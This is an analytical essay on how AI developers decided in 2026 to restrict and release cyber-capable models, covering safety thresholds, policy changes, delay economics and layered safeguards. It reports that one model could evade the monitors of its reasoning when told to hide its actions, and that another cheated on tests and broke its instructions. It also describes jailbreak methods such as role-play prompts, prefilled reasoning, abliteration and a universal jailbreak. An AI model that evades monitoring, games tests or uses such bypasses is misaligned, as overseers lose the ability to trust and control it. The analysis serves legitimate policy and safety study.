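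Google DeepMind may also consider rivals' models. If another company already sells an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, Google's release adds little danger, because an attacker could use the other model. This is a reasonable way to measure the effect of one release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful company sets the standard for all of them. Anthropic allows a similar argument, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from management, must approve any risk report that relies heavily on it.

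### How OpenAI classified and released Astra

OpenAI's tests in early August 2026 showed a large improvement in Astra's coding and cyber skills. On the evening of 6 August the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical capability, and announced this the next day. It continued some work on Astra but paused internal work that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, which included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, and stronger protection for the weights. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including during training, so that staff could interrupt risky actions.

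OpenAI had a second reason for caution. In July, its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a cyber test. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI paused some training for two weeks afterwards, including some of Astra's. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards. OpenAI published that post on 18 August and said the same day that it was rewriting its framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted its largest paused training run on 28 August, after putting new safety requirements in place.

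On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and said in the same announcement that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reports that the company would not give a release date that day, but the rollout began two days later. OpenAI initially limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend it to the vetted defenders in Daybreak Blue. It also warned that the safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, and would do so more often at first than the company ultimately wanted.

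The highest rating in OpenAI's framework thus led to 27 days of extra work and a public release of Astra with some abilities blocked. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra could sometimes evade the systems that monitor its reasoning when instructed to hide what it was doing, and that it was better at controlling that reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released it anyway, partly because Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in other tests. That may have been a sound decision, but it required OpenAI to weigh one kind of evidence against another, and applying the threshold could not replace that judgment.

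OpenAI made a different choice in November for GPT-6 Cyber. The Indian Express reports that this model is also rated Critical, up from High for GPT-5.6 Cyber, and that OpenAI opened it only to selected Daybreak Red customers. The difference is easy to justify, because OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to do the things that Astra's public version should refuse. But it means that outsiders can't predict from a rating alone who will get access to a model.

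### Who has to prove what

OpenAI's published rule for development applies when a model "reaches" the Critical threshold. On 7 August the company had not established that Astra had reached it, but tightened its controls anyway. Treating "cannot rule out" as a trigger reverses the burden of proof. Ordinarily, a model stays unrestricted until someone shows that it is dangerous, but under this trigger it is restricted unless the developer shows that it falls short of the threshold.

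The reason for the reversal is that the two possible mistakes do unequal harm. Suppose a delay causes a loss *C* and would prevent a harm of size *H* if the model is over the threshold, which has probability *p*. The delay is justified when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. If the harm would be 20 times as large as the loss from delay, the developer should delay release at any probability above 5%. A developer that waited until the model was more likely than not to be dangerous would act far too late. Nobody can estimate *C* and *H* precisely for a new model, but the argument holds as long as *H* is much larger than *C*.

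The reversed rule also changes a developer's incentives for testing. A company benefits from weak tests that find little when critics must prove danger, but it has a reason to pay for tests that could clear the model when it must prove safety itself. This works only if the company assesses its model against a threshold, because otherwise it will never announce that it cannot rule out that the model has crossed it.

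The main difficulty is that dangerous capabilities become harder to rule out as models improve. Astra, for instance, got a perfect score on ExploitBench, so the benchmark could not measure the limit of its abilities. Anthropic (2026) describes the same problem in biology as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models pass most of the quick tests, but this doesn't prove that the risk is either low or high. Laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

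In 2024, Anthropic began to require an affirmative case that a model was far enough from a capability threshold, and in May 2025 it activated stronger safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but conceded that this was increasingly difficult to establish with confidence and that its assessments were more subjective than it would like (Anthropic, 2026). Because testing alone could not settle the question, Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

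If no new model can be cleared, the "cannot rule out" rule no longer separates dangerous models from harmless ones and becomes a general requirement for strong safeguards. That may be the right policy, but its value then depends on how good the safeguards must be. The developer must also show that they are good enough, but the standard is vague. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 version, points out that OpenAI gave no required level of assurance and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The post also notes that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical models. Sixteen months later, the company had to develop much of that response while preparing to release a Critical model.

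### The discretion that developers keep

A developer can change the threshold as well as judge whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between 24 February and 8 July 2026. On 26 May it revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In June it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of that threshold, though less clearly than earlier models had. Outsiders cannot easily assess a revision made so close to a difficult judgement, because the same company made both. There is no evidence that the revision decided the outcome, and a company that learns more about a danger should improve its definition.

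Some of the amendments allowed more outside scrutiny. In April Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an external review of a risk report. In July it narrowed the group of employees who must receive the full report, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, but it also promised to disclose when it omits something from the public version. The board must approve every change to the policy in consultation with the trust, and Anthropic publishes the new version by the day it takes effect. The company can still weaken the policy under these rules, but it would be hard to do so in secret.

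External review is compulsory only when the risk report covers a model that Anthropic considers "highly capable" and the public version omits information that outsiders would need to assess the risk. A highly capable model is one that could replace all of the company's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or has dramatically accelerated AI progress. A model could be very dangerous in biology without meeting this definition. The reviewers may criticise Anthropic's reasoning in public, but they cannot stop a release.

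At OpenAI, management makes the final decision after the Safety Advisory Group gives its recommendations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Under the process described in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026), a model now needs one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it is released to customers. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee these decisions. The company has also introduced safety cases, and it cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model it held back because more time was needed to meet its standards.

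Such procedures depend on the people who carry them out. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. If the Financial Times is right, the company reorganised the staff responsible for its thresholds weeks before its first Critical rating. The quick announcement on 7 August suggests that somebody was still doing the work, but it doesn't show how independent they were.

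Google DeepMind discloses the least about who decides. Its framework refers to legal, compliance and safety reviews but doesn't name the people or committee who make the final decision. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis on Substack, welcomes the new tracked levels and stronger security standard but calls the governance section "thin" and finds little external accountability.

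### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Before 2026, Anthropic had promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever other companies did. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2 (May 2025), allowed the company to deploy a model only if the model was far enough from the policy's capability thresholds or the required safeguards were in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended the promise. Anthropic now separates the measures it plans to take regardless of its rivals from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but won't promise to take alone.

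Anthropic mainly argues that danger to the public depends on all developers together. If a careful company stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but wanted to prepare for it. It also gives practical reasons: ambiguous test results had made it hard to persuade others of the danger, governments had moved slowly, and some of the strongest safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. It cites the research institute RAND, which reported that security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

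Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and it has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The company also promises to delay a highly capable model if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and its own are worse.

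Anthropic kept the right to pause whenever it saw fit and used it in November, when it stopped the general release of new models. The news site Transformer therefore overstated the change when it titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026). But a right to pause gives outsiders much less assurance than a duty to pause. Anthropic's promise expires when a rival catches up, which is when pausing would be hardest and the promise would matter most. Anthropic also judges for itself whether it is ahead. If every leading developer adopted the same condition, a close race would release all of them from their promises at once.

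Anthropic replies that an unconditional promise it might be unable to keep would be no better. That is a fair argument against promising impossible security, but a less convincing one against holding back finished models, because Anthropic did so twice in 2026 and remained one of the leading developers. The November pause responded to weak safeguards against misuse, the kind of problem the old promise covered.

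### What governments can require

Anthropic recommends that third parties judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, ideally under national regulation that covers all the leading companies. Existing rules give governments much less control. In the United States, federal testing before release is voluntary. Google took part with Argon, and OpenAI said it would work with government agencies to test Astra. Officials can learn about a model's abilities early this way, but a voluntary process gives them no power to refuse a release.

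State laws mainly govern how developers document their decisions. Anthropic notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both require frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and lets California fine large developers up to $1 million per violation, including for failing to follow their own frameworks. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

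California can therefore punish a company for breaking its commitments, but the company still chooses what to commit to. Anthropic meets these legal requirements through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy. A breach of the policy is not automatically a breach of the framework that California enforces.

From August 2026, the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, allows the European Commission to evaluate a general-purpose model itself. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine a developer that refuses. The Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before release, so the company still makes the first decision about release.

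## Why delay release until safeguards are ready?

The argument for delay is that a few months of restricted access give defenders time to repair software, and the developer time to improve its safeguards, before attackers get an equally capable model. The argument has five premises, and each supports a different part of the policy.

| Premise | What it supports |
|---|---|
| The model gives attackers real uplift | Restricting access at all |
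| Defenders need time to act | Giving defenders the model before everyone else |
| Safeguards are weaker than the model on the day it is finished | Ending the delay when the safeguards are good enough, rather than on a fixed date |
| Nobody can fully undo a harmful release | Waiting while the danger is still uncertain |
| Others will soon have the same ability | Keeping the delay short and using it well |

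Restricting a model makes sense only if it would help attackers. If it would, a developer might wait for better safeguards even if defenders could do nothing with the extra time.

### The evidence for each premise

Tests of Mythos Preview provide much of the evidence for uplift in cybersecurity. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a remotely exploitable flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Engineers at an AI company aren't typical novices, and Anthropic didn't compare them with a group working without the model. Still, writing such an exploit normally takes specialist knowledge that they lacked.

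Defenders need time because fixing a flaw takes longer than finding one. The software's owner has to confirm the flaw, write a fix that breaks nothing else and persuade users to install it. At a conference in April, Kevin Mandia, founder of the security company Mandiant, predicted a "near-term window where offense is uniquely advantaged", according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* (2026). *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, similarly warns of severe vulnerability until organisations have fully deployed AI-based defences.

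Safeguards tend to come late because a developer has to learn what a model can do before it can block the dangerous parts. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the April announcement of restricted access to Mythos Preview for defenders, said the company still needed better ways to detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, so that early mistakes would do less harm.

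A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. SCMP's *How Anthropic’s Fable 5 shutdown could help China’s Zhipu GLM-5.2 gain ground* reports that Anthropic did so in June, suspending Claude Fable 5 worldwide after Washington decided to block foreign access to it. But withdrawing a model cannot recover what attackers took while it was available. A developer that waits can still release the model later, which favours waiting when it expects to learn something useful in the meantime.

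Delaying release offers protection only until rivals have similar capabilities, whether or not the developer's safeguards are ready by then. Anthropic said in April that it would "not be long before such capabilities proliferate", possibly to people who would not deploy them safely. If no rival were close, a developer could wait until its safeguards were excellent, but rivals are a few months behind.

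### The comparison with fuzzers

Carlini and colleagues expect models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare these models with fuzzers, programs that feed many random inputs to software and watch for crashes. Fuzzers did help attackers find flaws, as some people had feared when the tools came into wide use. But fuzzers such as AFL are now a standard part of defence, and the OSS-Fuzz project uses them to secure important open-source software.

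The comparison with fuzzers is plausible because defenders can search their code before anyone else sees it, and fixing a flaw once stops every attacker from using it. But it supports long-run optimism better than it supports delaying release. Attackers could download the fuzzer AFL too, and defenders still benefited more, without early access.

The strongest reason to delay is that Mythos Preview can both find a crash and work out how to exploit it. A fuzzer usually only finds the crash. Few people had the skill to exploit it, which gave defenders some protection while they caught up. Defenders now have much less of that protection. Carlini and colleagues say that defenders will benefit "eventually", but that attackers could gain more at first if developers release models carelessly.

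### What a few months are worth

A simple model shows what the delay might achieve. Suppose that widely used software contains 1,000 serious flaws that a new AI model can find. Defenders get the model first and repair a fixed share of the remaining flaws each month, until attackers get equal tools. Then:

flaws remaining = 1,000 × (1 − monthly repair share)^months of lead

| Lead over attackers | 20% repaired a month | 5% repaired a month |
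|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 months | 410 | 815 |
| 7 months | 210 | 698 |

The value of a delay depends as much on how fast defenders fix flaws as on how long their head start is. Suppose there are 1,000 flaws to fix. Defenders who repair 20% of the remaining flaws each month would have 640 left after two months, while those who repair 5% a month would still have about 700 after seven. The faster defenders would get down to 410 in four months, and the slower ones would need more than 17. A developer that withholds a model for longer may therefore achieve less than one that helps software owners test and distribute fixes.

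This also affects how likely the danger must be to justify a delay. The earlier 5% threshold, for a harm 20 times as large as the loss from delay, applies only if waiting prevents all of the harm. If the harm is instead proportional to the number of open flaws, a four-month delay prevents 59% of it at the fast repair rate and about 19% at the slow one. The threshold then rises to 8.5% or 27%, respectively. Better safeguards would prevent more of the harm and lower both thresholds.

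The model leaves out new flaws. If programmers add 50 serious flaws a month to an initial 1,000, and defenders repair 5% of the total each month, the total stays at 1,000. If defenders repair 20% each month, it falls to about 557 after four months and eventually levels off at 250. CSIS cites experts who warn that more than 10% of AI-generated code contains vulnerabilities, so AI may be adding flaws while it helps remove them.

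A count of flaws can also overstate how much safer an organisation has become, since an attacker may need only one way in. Suppose a company's software contained five of the original 1,000 flaws. If 41% of all flaws remain, and each was equally likely to be repaired, there is a 93% chance that the company still has at least one of its five. After seven months at the fast rate, the chance is 69%. Defenders can do better by repairing the most dangerous flaws first.

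Users also remain exposed to a flaw until they install the fix. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave GLM-5.3-Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Z.ai, public information about a recent Chrome flaw and another known flaw. The model combined them into a working exploit in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices. Publishing a fix can show attackers where the flaw was, so finding flaws faster could make users who are slow to install fixes less safe.

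Nobody has measured a single repair rate for all software. Fewer than 1% of the flaws Mythos Preview found had been fully patched as of April, but the software's owners had had only a few weeks to work on them. CSIS supports a 30-day government review of new models before release, which President Trump called for in an executive order in June. Thirty days would allow 200 flaws to be repaired at the fast rate and 50 at the slow rate, assuming defenders can use the model during the review.

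### Why biology is different

A software company can send the same fix to millions of computers within days. The nearest equivalents in biology, which are vaccines, treatments and systems for spotting outbreaks, take much longer to prepare, and most vaccines and treatments work only against particular diseases. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which scientists developed unusually fast, took most of a year to go from a published genetic sequence to authorisation.

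Early access also helps defenders less in biology than in cybersecurity. Software owners can use a list of flaws to see exactly what to repair, but a list of new ways to cause disease would be dangerous to write down, and many entries would have no remedy. In the worked example, the monthly repair share would therefore be close to zero. If it were 1%, 961 of the 1,000 weaknesses would remain after four months.

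In biology, delay mainly gives developers time to improve safeguards, and it allows some time for slower countermeasures. A permanent block on the most dangerous requests is therefore easier to justify than in cybersecurity, where defenders often need the same abilities as attackers. The eventual release of an equally capable open-weight model is also more worrying, because a closed developer's refusals will not stop anyone who can use the open model. Society would then have to rely more on obstacles outside the model, such as checks by companies that make DNA to order.

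### How long is the lead?

A lead over open-weight models matters more to defenders than a lead over closed rivals, because users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards, while closed rivals can apply their own. Epoch AI once put the average lag of the best open-weight models at three months on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months.

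That index covers general ability, and the lag may differ in cybersecurity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured the cybersecurity lag in July, using 70 short tasks and its simulated attacks on networks. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, performed about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and about as well on the simulated attacks as Claude Opus 4.5, which was seven months older. AISI considers the simulated attacks weaker evidence because it has fewer of them. AISI calls the lag a "preparation time" for defenders.

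*Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also found that the model performed about as well as Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks, but overall it matched the older GPT-5.2. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI found a longer lag for another Chinese model in the spring. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newest estimate, for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

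| Source | Open-weight models and measure | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January, general ability | 4 months |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's tests of April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 months (6 to 10 in 2025) |
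| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 months |

Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers cannot train on, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as long as public tests show. That would raise Epoch AI's four-month estimate to nearly eight months. But private testers often run open models through outside companies, which may run them badly and make the gap look too large.

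An average is also the wrong figure for planning a delay, because an attacker can pick the best open model available. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, another leading Chinese model, was well below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. That gap gave defenders little protection, because GLM-5.3 appeared a month later. Z.ai had specifically trained it to find vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

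### Has GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview?

On 29 September, Anthropic declared that the head start it had given defenders was over. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Their main evidence is from ExploitBench, the set of 41 old Chrome flaws. GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

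On Anthropic's own test of 100 exploitation tasks, GLM-5.3 gained full control of the program in 4%. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* reports 6% for Mythos Preview and zero for two other leading open-weight models. GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 also failed every task. A difference of two tasks in 100 is too small to separate GLM-5.3 from Mythos Preview, but the other models' failures suggest that these two have an exploitation ability the others lack.

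These results cover only exploits, which are one part of an attack. The 410 attempts would be ten for each flaw, so the totals don't show whether GLM-5.3 succeeded on as many different flaws as Mythos Preview did. Epoch AI's broader cyber index seems to place GLM-5.3 lower. A lag of six to seven months, counted from its release in August, would put it level with the best models of January or February, before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So the claim that GLM-5.3 nearly matches Mythos Preview is well supported for exploits but not for whole attacks.

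Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so outside tests matter. Fasano and colleagues cite CAISI's finding that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model succeeded at multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular. In separate tests, the model broke its instructions, which is a reason to check that high scores from any tester reflect real skill.

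There is less doubt that users can get round GLM-5.3's safeguards. Anthropic did so between 64% and 100% of the time with simple tricks, such as telling the model to play the part of an attacking agent or writing the start of its reasoning for it. Anthropic also altered the weights to remove the model's tendency to refuse, a technique called abliteration. Tom's Hardware reports that GLM-5.3 then refused only 6% of harmful requests, but points out that running the altered model takes a great deal of computing power. A criminal group could rent servers to run it, though someone with only a laptop could not.

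Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August. Defenders therefore led users of open models in building exploits for a little under five months. This is close to the four months in the worked example, and too short for most organisations to have rebuilt their defences.

### Do rivals make the delay pointless?

Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the danger comes from open models already in circulation. He says that most criminal groups need help with many tasks, from breaking into a network to staying inside it, rather than with a single skill such as writing exploits, and that an open model can provide this help privately. If he is right, attackers gained more from an ordinary model that no developer could monitor than from the exceptional one Anthropic restricted.

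Defenders may not need Mythos. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reports that researchers can find many of the same bugs without it, and that the security company Aisle claims to outperform it in several tests. Baptista and Chen report for Reuters that Z.ai objects to restricted access, arguing that small security teams and open-source developers should have advanced defensive tools too. On this view, delay withholds help from the defenders with the fewest resources and does little to stop attackers.

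One reply is that the withheld model could do more than the open models of the time. On average, GLM-5.2 stalled around step 11 of AISI's 32-step simulated attack, while Mythos Preview had completed the whole attack in several runs. Aisle's claim is self-reported, and finding bugs is the easier part of the work. Saxe's argument shows that defenders have other urgent problems, but giving attackers a stronger tool would have made those problems worse.

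Rivals also don't always release at once. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, says the launch lent credibility to both sides of the debate over open models. Z.ai accepted the principle of delay but gained little time for repairs. In the worked example, two weeks allow about 100 repairs at the fast rate and 25 at the slow one.

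Restrictions may send customers to less careful developers, but customers have less reason to leave when a developer delays a new model while still selling its older ones, or blocks only some requests. SCMP reported that the suspension of Fable 5 gave Chinese companies an opening to win customers. That suspension was complete and followed a government decision, and a customer who has lost access overnight has good reason to prefer a model that nobody can switch off.

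The objection about rivals becomes much stronger once an open model catches up. Since the end of August, withholding exploits like those Mythos Preview can write has mainly hindered people who can't or won't use GLM-5.3. That may still stop some novices, but it gives defenders no further lead. A developer therefore has to justify each delay by comparing the held-back model with the best open model. GPT-6 Cyber appears to be stronger than Mythos Preview, so OpenAI can probably still justify a delay.

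### Is the warning publicity?

A company that calls its product too dangerous to sell is also telling customers and investors that the product is powerful. Anthropic filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, which strengthens the suspicion that such warnings are marketing. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto mentions "a marketing ploy ahead of the IPO" as one reading of Amodei's September essay on slowing AI development, but does not endorse that reading. Tom's Hardware notes that Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 just days after raising the alarm.

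In *Claude Mythos*, the AI blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) accepts Anthropic's account for the usual reasons. The company had publicly demonstrated numerous bugs and won the cooperation of some of the world's largest technology firms, and he argues that false claims would quickly backfire.

This is a good reply to the charge that Anthropic invented the danger, and the British institute's later tests strengthen it, but it doesn't show that danger was the only motive for the delay. The partners received free use of a valuable model, so their cooperation shows that they found it useful, not that they agreed the public should wait. The warning could also have been good publicity even if it was true. We can't tell from the public record whether Anthropic would have acted differently if nobody had been watching.

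The September releases are weak evidence of bad faith. Anthropic had argued for pacing the whole industry, and a company can favour a rule for everyone and keep competing until there is one without contradicting itself. It would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had released a model that failed the company's own safety tests, or kept one back after its safeguards had passed them.

### Scarce computers and commercial advantage

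Another suspicion is that a developer holds a model back because it can't serve everyone who wants it. A large model needs many expensive chips for each user, and a safety warning sounds better than admitting to a shortage. Anthropic's prices for Mythos Preview fit this explanation. After the free credits ran out, partners were to pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, 12.5 times Argon's introductory prices.

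But a company short of chips could limit use by price or sell a fixed number of subscriptions. It would have no reason to give access mainly to organisations that defend or maintain important software. Scarcity also doesn't explain why Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests on the public Fable 5, since a biology request takes no more computing power than a legal request of the same length. Scarcity may have made delaying Mythos less costly to Anthropic, but it poorly explains the restrictions as a whole.

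It is easier to identify who accuses developers of seeking commercial advantage. Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to a system in which a few closed developers control the best defensive tools. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted by Alberto, called Amodei's September proposal to slow the industry an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in technology. Restricted access easily invites the same suspicion, because a company that chooses who gets a model can favour its partners.

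A developer can also use a model internally while delaying its release. Staff can use it to write code and build its successor while competitors have nothing comparable to buy. The developer then loses some sales but not necessarily its technical lead. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI makes a related criticism of Anthropic. His list of the company's recent conduct, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, includes heavy spending on computing to speed up its own AI research.

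The main reply is that delay gives rivals a chance to catch up in the market, as happened with Mythos. Epoch AI dates OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to 23 April. AISI found that GPT-5.5, like Mythos Preview, made one of the largest jumps in cyber ability the institute had measured. OpenAI could sell its model from that month, while Anthropic sold nothing comparable to the public until June. Anthropic may have gained from using Mythos internally, but the delay gave a direct competitor more than a month to win customers.

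### Amodei's list of costly decisions

Amodei answered Calvin on X on 21 October. Constantin (2026), in *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top*, reports that he named nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. Two of them concern restricted models: the delay of Mythos and the company's strict biology safeguards. The others, as thezvi lists them, are:

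- Anthropic's role in California's SB 53 safety law
- an essay on AI policy
- a dispute with the US Department of War
- support for controls on chip exports
- a refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control
- long public reports on its models
- a gift of 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund

Amodei said that the biology safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals use them as a selling point against Anthropic. He also said that the company had seen and blocked possible attempts to use its models for biological weapons. He defended the wider strategy as a "race to the top", in which a leading company shows that it can build AI responsibly and so raises the standard for others. He conceded that this works only if the company stays at the frontier. That gives Anthropic a safety reason to compete hard, which makes it difficult for outsiders to distinguish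 its safety motives from its commercial ones.

Mowshowitz thinks the decisions came at a substantial cost, but that other legitimate considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. This seems a fair reading of the Mythos delay. In April Anthropic could hardly have sold a model with such abilities to the general public, and a disaster would have hurt its business as well as the public. The public is protected even when a company makes the safe choice partly out of self-interest. The motive matters more for predicting what the company will do when safety and profit conflict.

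Amodei's count of four months may also overstate how long safety concerns delayed release. Anthropic had said in April that it did not plan to release Mythos Preview itself, and the models it sold in June were new. Some of the four months may have gone into ordinary product development that would have happened anyway, so the figure is best treated as an upper limit.

Dated records could settle much of this if they showed when Anthropic had a model ready to sell, how its safeguards performed then and in June, and whether it had enough computing power for a general launch. If the safeguards failed early tests and passed later ones while enough chips were available, Amodei's account would be largely confirmed. If the launch waited for new chips, the critics' explanation would be more plausible. Internal sales forecasts from February would help measure the cost of the delay, because managers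 made them before anyone needed to defend the decision.

Anthropic's stock-market filing is a partial check, since US law penalises companies that mislead investors in such documents, but companies need not use them to explain the timing of one product. The independent evaluators whom Anthropic has promised to admit could check more thoroughly by comparing the dates directly, and could publish their conclusion without revealing the model's dangerous abilities or the company's trade secrets.

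## What safeguards come before general release, and how are they judged?

Anthropic and OpenAI use several layers of safeguards on a frontier model because each layer misses some misuse. They test the layers and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough for general release. Both companies publish figures for how individual layers perform, but the announcements of their 2026 models don't include a score the safeguards had to reach.

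### The layers a request passes through

The first safeguard is a check on the user's account, which lets a developer turn away known abusers and treat suspicious accounts more strictly. With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI refuses a broader range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk. Such checks catch people who return after earlier abuse, but they miss people with no record and are weak against organised groups. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the September announcement of an update to Claude Fable 5, describes large-scale copying of advanced models' abilities through thousands of fake accounts.

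The model itself may then decline, because developers train it to refuse harmful requests. OpenAI tests this with jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In one set of cyber jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Trained refusals work best when the purpose of a request is clear. They can miss harmful work that looks like an ordinary task, because the model can judge only from the conversation.

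Misuse classifiers provide a check that doesn't depend on the model's own judgement. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers work in two stages. A small, fast detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's activations, the internal numbers the model computes as it processes a conversation. The probe sends the small part that looks suspicious to a separate language model, which is slower and uses the probe's result to help decide whether to block the conversation. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the classifiers respond to harmful answers as well as harmful requests, so they can stop a dangerous answer to an innocent-looking question.

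On ExploitBench, the set of old Chrome flaws, Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts (99.3%). The model was openly building exploits in this test, so the result shows how well the classifiers recognise undisguised attacks. They took an average of 27 turns (rounds in which the model acts and sees the result) to respond, so the model could do some of the work before being blocked.

Some misuse is visible only across several conversations that each look harmless alone. Developers search for such patterns afterwards, and OpenAI has widened the context that its monitoring systems use for high-risk users. This monitoring can come too late to prevent the first harm. It also requires the developer to store conversations, which many businesses don't want.

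Anthropic at first required all Fable 5 traffic to be stored for 30 days. It is now introducing a system for large customers, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, that keeps the data in the customer's own cloud storage and by default leaves any human review to the customer. Until the system is ready, Anthropic lets eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with no data retention. That protects their privacy but leaves Anthropic with little data for detecting patterns across sessions.

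The last layer is the developer's response to abuse it finds, which can include closing the account, retraining a classifier and warning other companies or the authorities. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock rapid-response programme, and Anthropic said in June that it was setting up a team to watch for jailbreak reports day and night. A quick response limits how often others can repeat an attack.

If the layers failed independently, refusals that let 8.5% of attacks through and a classifier that misses 1% would together let through fewer than one attack in a thousand. But the failures can coincide, because someone who finds a technique that defeats every layer can reuse it. The UK's AI Security Institute found such a technique, called a universal jailbreak, for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the jailbreak produced prohibited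 content for every malicious cyber query OpenAI had supplied, including in long agentic tasks.

### Why most flagged requests are innocent

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the legitimate ones. It would block 99 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so about 1% of the requests it blocks would be malicious.

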